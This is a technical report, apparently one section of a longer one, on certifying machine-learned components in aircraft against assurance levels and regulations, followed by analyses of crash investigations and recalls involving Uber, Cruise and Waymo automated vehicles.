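The class of a failure condition sets a limit on its probability and an assurance level. The table gives the usual values for large aeroplanes, for which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the current guidance. The targets for small aircraft are less strict.

| Class | Typical worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
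|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a large loss of safety margin | $10^{-7}$ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | $10^{-3}$ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

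Regulators call a catastrophic condition that meets its limit "extremely improbable". The training company Sassofia (2023) defines this as so unlikely that nobody expects it during the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates $9 \times 10^7$ hours. At the limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the chance that the condition occurs in that fleet is about 9 per cent.

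The number came from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them, or $10^{-7}$ per flight hour, were due to aircraft systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate among them, which gives $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for each. Because the limit applies to each condition separately, an aircraft with 300 such conditions could have three times the intended total risk. Werling and colleagues raised the same objection to the car industry's hazard ratings.

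The probability limit applies to hardware that breaks, while the assurance level applies to mistakes that people make during development, such as a wrong requirement or a programming error. Engineers assign a level first to each function and then to the hardware and software items that carry it out. To decide whether an item may have a lower level than its function, they look for functional failure sets. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), slides from an FAA conference, defines a functional failure set as one member, or a specific group of members, whose anomalous behaviour leads to the failure condition. It corresponds to a minimal cut set in a fault tree but also covers development errors.

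If the set has only one member, that member gets the full assurance level, but if it has several independent members, engineers may choose between two ways of sharing the rigour among them.

| Failure condition | Single member | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One member at A, the others at C or higher | Two members at B, any others at C or higher |
| Hazardous | B | One member at B, the others at D or higher | Two members at C, any others at D or higher |
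| Major | C | One member at C, the others by their own effects | Two members at D, any others by their own effects |

Each member must also meet the level that its own failure would require. For the two most severe classes, the reduction is limited to two levels, however many members the set has. This is more cautious than multiplying failure probabilities, which would allow another reduction for each added member.

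Independent functions must have different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement cannot affect both. The items must also be developed separately, so that they do not share a design or coding mistake. As with decomposition in ISO 26262, engineers argue for independence and do not have to measure a correlation.

### A learned function with a conventional monitor

Suppose a neural network sets an aircraft's pitch angle during the climb, to save fuel. A conventional monitor reads the airspeed from its own sensors. If the airspeed falls too close to the stall speed, the monitor disconnects the network and hands control to an ordinary autopilot.

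The hazard assessment has two relevant failure conditions. An uncorrected wrong pitch command is catastrophic because it can stall the aircraft near the ground. Loss of the fuel-saving function is minor because the aircraft continues on its ordinary autopilot.

The catastrophic condition occurs only if the network gives a dangerous command and the protection (the monitor, the switch and the autopilot) also fails. If the two are independent, engineers can develop the protection at level A and the network at level C, or both at level B. A network failure is minor when the protection works, which would justify level D for the network, but the rule for catastrophic conditions sets a minimum of C. Most engineers would probably choose levels A and C, because a speed check is much easier to develop at level A than a network is at level B.

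The levels do not show whether the protection is good enough. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the probability that the monitor's airspeed reading is wrong at that moment is one in a million. The aircraft then stalls at a rate of

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour,}$$

which uses up the whole allowance. If the network gave dangerous commands ten times as often, the airspeed sensors would have to be ten times more reliable, but the assurance levels would stay the same.

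Usual practice would also leave the network's error out of this calculation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* explains that the recommended fault tree for an aircraft excludes software errors. If a hardware fault in the network's computer causes a dangerous command once in 100,000 hours, the tree would include only that fault and give a rate of $10^{-11}$, which is a hundred times too low.

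### Development errors without a probability

Aviation controls software errors through rigorous development and deliberately leaves them out of the fault tree. Its software guideline, DO-178C, sets stricter checks at each higher level. At level C, developers' tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, the tests must also produce every outcome of every decision. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Developers must also trace the code back to requirements to find any code that no requirement covers.

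These checks lose most of their value for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve full coverage. Engineers also cannot trace a network's numerical weights to requirements. The authors work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they have a commercial interest in getting learned systems approved, but they state these difficulties plainly.

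Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, has been writing a guideline for learned components, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, keeps aviation's traditional premise that a deployed model is software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. Qualified software may still have open problem reports, which record known defects. The dataset of slides also describes a performance-based approach, in which safety depends on thresholds and accepted errors.

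The two positions are compatible if the requirement includes the accepted error rate. A detector that misses 8 per cent of signs is then correct if its requirement allows it to miss 10 per cent. The safety argument then depends on how the 10 per cent was derived. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* works through such a derivation.

It starts from the limit of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour for the minor failure condition. A fault tree allots the sign detector a failure probability of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight, which the paper halves because an average flight meets two "No Entry" signs. The detector processes 12 images of each sign while there is still time to stop, and the software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore misses the sign when the network fails on seven or more images. If the network misses each image independently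 with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

At $p = 0.1$ the result is $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a quarter of the allowance of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The result reaches the allowance at $p = 0.124$. The paper therefore requires the network to miss at most one image in ten.

This calculation fails when errors persist, as with the stopped car. If one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images, those missed signs alone amount to five times the allowance, yet the network can still pass with an overall miss rate just under 10 per cent.

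The paper uses the formula only to set requirements, and says that engineers must verify the finished detector on realistic sequences. That takes much more data than checking the error rate per image, for which the paper calculates that 26,393 independent images would be enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than two signs in 10,000, engineers would need about 15,000 separate encounters without a miss, or 180,000 images.

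Regulators also ask for statistical evidence. In a conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests questions that authorities could ask applicants, including how they verified the model's performance, generalisation and robustness. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's guidance calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as the expected error, the confidence in that figure and the effect of small input changes. It is concerned that ARP6983 focuses on the development process instead of the finished model.

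The accepted error rate is in effect a failure rate, even if it is left out of the fault tree. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* includes it in the tree as an event called insufficient performance, and acknowledges that this departs from convention. Under the committee's wording, accepted errors are not failures, because the software still meets its requirements. But those errors still propagate to the rest of the aircraft. In the climb example, an analyst who left them out could not tell how reliable the airspeed sensors must be.

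### Limits on learned components

The first issue of ARP6983 will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples before use and do not change in flight. According to the committee's slides, engineers cannot use it for items above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

Similarly, EASA will for now accept only learned components that contain no items at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA does not allow the level to be reduced simply because the learned component is part of a larger system.

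This last rule is ambiguous for the climb example. If it forbids only automatic reductions, the network can keep its level C because that level depends on an independent monitor. If it forbids every reduction for a learned item, the network needs level A, and EASA will not accept it. The word "simply" supports the more lenient interpretation, but a company would want EASA to clarify the rule before designing the system. Under either interpretation, the company cannot instead develop both the network and the protection at level B.

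The FAA has no comparable general rule and decides case by case. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing in use. The agency will start with learned systems. It plans to begin with low-criticality uses and move to more critical ones as it gains experience. It also wants to use existing processes wherever they are adequate.

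Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the clearest example, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D, and Collins chose it partly for that reason. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the document it usually uses to resolve a new certification question in a particular project.

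The requirements for the network were not relaxed on the grounds that it was one part of a larger program. The case therefore shows that a regulator can fit a neural network into existing procedures, but it is weak evidence that this would work at higher assurance levels. Here a pilot can reject a poor altitude, and the engineers could presumably check the network against the algorithm it replaces, whereas a network that interprets camera images has no such algorithm to be checked against.

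### Where the rules stand

ARP6983 has taken longer than planned. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the European version as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The use cases and other supporting documents are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to work without official examples.

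EASA's guidance is also provisional. The second issue of its concept paper (2024) states that it is not definitive or detailed guidance, although the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "Level 3" systems that may operate without a human present. EASA's AI levels describe how much a human still does and are separate from assurance levels. A Level 1 system that only advises a pilot could still need a high DAL if the pilot had no time to check its advice.

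The agency published its first proposed regulation on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period ended in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by 10 September. The agency also plans a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) gave 2026 as the planned date, but the proposal had not appeared by September.

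Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals of learned systems by the end of 2025. The agency's September 2026 conference paper lists its guidance, proposed regulation and research, but no approved product.

### The case for a ceiling at level C

One reason to stop at level C is statistical. To show from failure-free operation alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model meets its failure-rate limit, engineers would need about 3,000 hours for a minor condition, 300,000 for a major one, 30 million for a hazardous one and 3 billion for a catastrophic one. For conventional software, engineers use coverage and traceability instead of such tests. Networks have no equivalent, so engineers have neither kind of evidence at levels A and B.

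Other methods do not yet fill the gap. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) cites a review which found that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification can prove that a network has a stated property, but one early method's computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center conclude that developers have shown conventional assurance to be compatible with learned systems only up to level C, and only for selected applications.

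Pilots have also objected to weaker standards. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' body ECA considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or follow their decisions, and says that calling a system AI does not justify less control over it. This argument is weaker where a simple monitor limits what the network can do, because the crew and the regulator then mainly need to understand the monitor.

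The ceiling could keep out a learned function that would make flying safer. EASA states that some uses of AI reduce risk in ways that conventional methods cannot. But the agency presents the ceiling as temporary, and a level D or C function can provide operating experience at much lower risk.

### The case for crediting bounded architectures

Those who want more credit argue that engineers can limit the effect of a network's errors even if they cannot verify the network itself. The strongest example is collision avoidance. ACAS X, a new kind of conventional system, looks up its advice in a huge table. One heavily reduced version still needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes. A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but an error in the approximation could direct the pilot towards the other aircraft.

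Christensen and colleagues correct these errors with what they call a Safety Net. They run the trained network on every point in the original table and use a small second table to store the points it gets wrong. In flight, the system checks the second table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the data. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice, and it gave the right answer at every point in the original table.

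The committee's statement that software is either correct or incorrect is literally true here, because the original table is the specification and engineers have checked all of it. The network's error rate affects only how much memory is needed, so the presence of a network is little reason to limit such an item to level C.

However, the guarantee covers only the grid points that Christensen and colleagues checked, and real aircraft also fly through the positions in between. An earlier Safety Net study covered continuous regions by dividing the space into 304,000 boxes, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. The 2026 tests used simplified versions of the avoidance system, and the full versions are up to 10,000 times larger.

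The method also needs a complete table of right answers. The GE runway study used tiny images of 8 by 16 grey pixels, but even these have about $10^{308}$ possible versions if each pixel has 256 shades, so nobody can list the right steering correction for each one.

For networks without such a table, engineers can use a monitor like the one in the climb example, an approach called run-time assurance. The applicant asks the regulator to rely on limits that verified software enforces during flight, rather than on the network's accuracy. This works best when ordinary sensors can measure the dangerous outcome, such as low airspeed. It works less well for a sign detector, because no ordinary sensor can read signs.

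Dmitriev and colleagues use a second network for this purpose. Their level C system compares two sign detectors, each developed to level D, and withholds the result if they disagree. This follows the option of developing two members to level D for a major condition. To make the networks independent, the researchers used different network designs, programming languages and flight simulators, and had different people develop each one. The requirements also call for different electronic hardware.

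The two networks are still not fully independent. Both receive images from the same forward-facing camera, and their training data requirements list the same three airports and four times of day, none of them at night. If the aircraft taxis at night, both networks are outside the conditions they were trained for. Two detections count as agreement if they name the same sign and their overlap is at least 32 per cent of the area they cover together. The researchers chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, not by measuring how often both networks make the same dangerous error.

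A regulator could reasonably give these three designs different amounts of credit. The Safety Net replaces every known wrong answer, and engineers can verify the whole system against its specification. The climb monitor does not correct the network's errors but prevents one well-defined consequence, so its credit depends on the sensors and the time available. The paired sign detectors may share errors that comparing their outputs cannot reveal, and developing them separately is weak evidence that they do not. For that pair, EASA seems justified in refusing to lower the assurance level without further proof. The extra work is modest, because each network would have to meet level C instead of D.

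## Accident investigations of automated vehicles

Hazard assessments and simulations predict how an error might spread through a system. Accident investigators start from harm that has already happened and work back through the safeguards the vehicle actually had. The division below into local, next-higher and end effects is this report's interpretation of their findings.

### Tempe, March 2018

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concerns a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the SUV struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise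 the system.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
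| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates | None |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
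| 0.02 | 63 km/h | | | Operator turns the wheel |

Uber's software never classified the woman walking across the road as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her recorded positions and treated her as a new object, even though she was moving steadily. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, so it did not predict that she would enter the SUV's path until she was almost in it. Even the correct classification might not have been enough to predict her path in time, because the software did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing only from her measured movement, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

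The local effect was a changing label, the next-higher effect was a wrong predicted path, and the end effect was a fatal collision. The worksheet would have needed a row for an object whose label keeps changing, similar to the "object loses its identity" row that simulated crossings suggest. A row for "pedestrian not detected" would not have covered this failure, because the system had detected the pedestrian.

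Uber capped the system's braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 km/h, so the software had to recognise the danger at least 2.1 seconds before impact, but it did so only 1.2 seconds before.

When an emergency required harder braking than the limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The operator got no warning when the delay began. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision after the delay, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

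The table gives a rough estimate of the harm this caused. The SUV was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. The calculation leaves out any delay in the brakes and uses the injury formula in EPSM to estimate the chance of death.

| Braking after the emergency was recognised | Impact speed | Chance of death at age 49 |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 63 km/h | 31% |
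| No suppression, same limits | 56 km/h | 14% |
| No suppression, build-up limit raised to 20 m/s³ | 37 km/h | 2% |

Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed by only about 7 km/h, because the braking would still have built up slowly. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the jerk limit, which caps how quickly braking can build up, to 20 m/s³.

The SUV also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its brake prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. However, Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and the SUV was travelling at about the top speed at which the brake was designed to react to pedestrians.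 Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom produced better evidence by testing the same model of car on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the SUV was moving, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator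 in each car.

The NTSB established that Uber had removed several layers of protection. On one interpretation, an analyst who examined one change at a time could have accepted each one, because the worksheet would still have listed another safeguard. The FMECA rule for backups is stricter. It requires an analyst rating "operator not watching" to assume that the software has already failed to recognise someone. With Volvo's automatic braking switched off, the end effect is then a death.

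Uber later simulated the crash with new software that kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber made these changes in response to this crash, the result is weak evidence about how the software would handle other pedestrians.

### San Francisco, October 2023

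Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, the human driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned, which includes a partly redacted engineering analysis.

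| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane 6.6 metres ahead, when immediate braking would still prevent contact |
| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
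| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes it slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres |

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a subsystem decides after a collision whether the car should leave the traffic lane or stay where it is. The decision depends on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the subsystem wrongly registered a side collision, so the car tried to pull over.

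According to Koopman, the subsystem relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian. The engineering analysis also found that a mapping error contributed to the car moving off, which Cruise's recall report does not mention.

The accounts also differ on where the pedestrian was. Cruise wrote that the Nissan propelled her onto the ground, and that the defect could appear after a collision with someone low on the ground. Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on the Cruise car's bonnet before it ran over her. If so, the defect could occur in a wider range of collisions than Cruise's description suggests.

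The local effect was a wrong impact location, which led the subsystem to choose the wrong response. The end effect was that the car dragged a person. The engineering analysis identified no hardware or software failure, so every component along the path worked as designed but on wrong information.

A fallback should bring the vehicle to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the standard definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. The Cruise car stopped, but it moved again after a twentieth of a second to look for a better position. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under or in front of the car, and the software had lost track of the person who was there.

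A fallback does not always lead to a safe state. In this case, the loss of tracking that made the fallback necessary also caused it to select the wrong action. A success rate measured on ordinary pull-over manoeuvres would therefore overstate the fallback's reliability in the cases where it matters most.

A worksheet row for "collision subsystem reports the wrong impact location" could have exposed the problem. The rule for backups requires the analyst to assume that a collision has already happened. A person under the car is then an obvious possibility, so the row belongs in Category I. The system was missing a check for people around and under the car before it moved again, or a pause for a human decision. Koopman recommends both. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. A side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, but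 the software never classified or tracked them.

Someone might still have deleted the row as too unlikely. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The car did not recognise that a person was trapped, but when a wheel spun against her body, it detected a problem with its motion and slowed to a stop. Without that safeguard, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

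### Two collisions with one towed truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

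Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) attributes the risk to a wrong prediction of the towed pickup's motion, so the local effect was a wrong predicted path. The next-higher effect was presumably a planned route through space that the pickup would occupy, and the end effect was contact. Waymo left the report's cause field blank. Its chief safety officer blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, according to the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*. This identifies the triggering condition but not why the software handled it badly.

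All 444 recalled vehicles had the defect, so any of them could have made the same mistake if it met this truck. Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare, which may be true of a car chosen at random. But after the first collision, the truck was still on the road in an area where other Waymo cars were driving, so a second encounter was much more likely than usual.

A worksheet for a single car could estimate the average risk correctly and still miss this cluster. A row for "all cars mispredict the same object" would list the end effect as repeated collisions until the object leaves or someone intervenes. It would also show the need to warn the other cars within minutes. Any arrangements Waymo had did not keep the second car away from the truck. The company began installing corrected software nine days later.

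Another company, Cruise, had already corrected a related weakness in March 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes software that could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles. An analyst who generalised that recall to any vehicle whose parts point in different directions might have thought of a pickup on a tow truck, although the connection is easier to see in hindsight and the two kinds of vehicle move differently.

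### Closed roads and school buses

More recent recalls concern errors in interpreting a situation. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis. Several had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that the software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures.

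In November, Waymo issued two more recalls, days after California had barred its robotaxis from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals during manual traffic control (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

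According to The Machine Record's incident register entry *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California's motor vehicle department found that three Waymo robotaxis drove into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes.

On a worksheet, the local effect would be a closure that the software does not recognise. The planner then treats the lane as usable, and the end effect could be a collision with a road worker. The detector might miss the cones and signs, or it might report them all but no later step concludes that the lane is closed. These errors need separate rows because they have different remedies. A second sensor might catch missed cones, but it would not help if the software detects the cones and still fails to conclude that the lane is closed. An envelope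 checker that only keeps a safe distance from obstacles would not help with that error either, because a closed lane can be empty for a long way. Up-to-date closure data from road authorities could protect against both errors.

A second Waymo case shows why a software update alone does not justify closing a row. Waymo robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The company issued a recall in December 2025 and said it had fully deployed the correction by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

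The correction may still have had an effect. Nearly a year had passed since the deployment, and the number of incidents also depends on how far the cars drive and how closely people watch them. But cars were still passing stopped buses, so an analyst would need a new measurement before lowering the row's probability. Waymo reported no collisions in this case either, but the row is in Category I because the worst potential consequence is the death of a child crossing in front of the bus.

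### Limits of accident evidence

An accident proves that an error can get through all of a system's protection, but it is little help in estimating $\beta$, because errors that the protection stops rarely lead to an investigation. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the crash. If a car changed its classification of someone crossing the road once in every ten trips, the crash would be one death in 5,000 such errors, compared with one in 500,000 if the error happened ten times per trip. To find the actual rate, someone would have to count the harmless cases in the driving logs.

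Even with that count, a single death would give only a rough estimate of $\beta$. If deaths occur at random at a constant average rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number, given one observed death, is about 0.03 to 5.6. The highest plausible value of $\beta$ would therefore be about 200 times the lowest.

Lists of minor crashes also may not show whether a false detection caused a collision. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Braking for ghost objects could cause such collisions, but so could an inattentive driver behind a car that had stopped correctly. These counts therefore cannot be used to calculate a rate for the row "false detection causes a rear-end collision".

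According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 reports that involved a conflict between one of its cars and a pedestrian, and five of these ended in a collision. The collision rate per reported conflict is therefore 0.4 per cent. This rate resembles $\beta$, but an analyst cannot use it as the effect probability of a missed pedestrian, because a conflict can arise from a pedestrian's behaviour without any model error, and a model error causes no conflict if nobody is nearby.

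Companies also decide what goes into their reports. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise's first two written reports on the San Francisco crash left out the dragging. Cruise had given the agency a full video, but anyone who relied on the written reports would have recorded only that another driver started the collision and that the Cruise car braked and stopped. The fallback's failure appeared only in the third report, a month after the crash. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Koopman advises readers to assume that even the investigation Cruise commissioned presents the company as favourably as possible.

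To estimate a frequency, engineers need data from ordinary driving as well as accidents. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and simulating comparable situations. It estimated that its collision subsystem could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average speed of 15 mph, that is between $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour for this subsystem alone, or 15 to 150 times the road target of $10^{-8}$ failures per hour.
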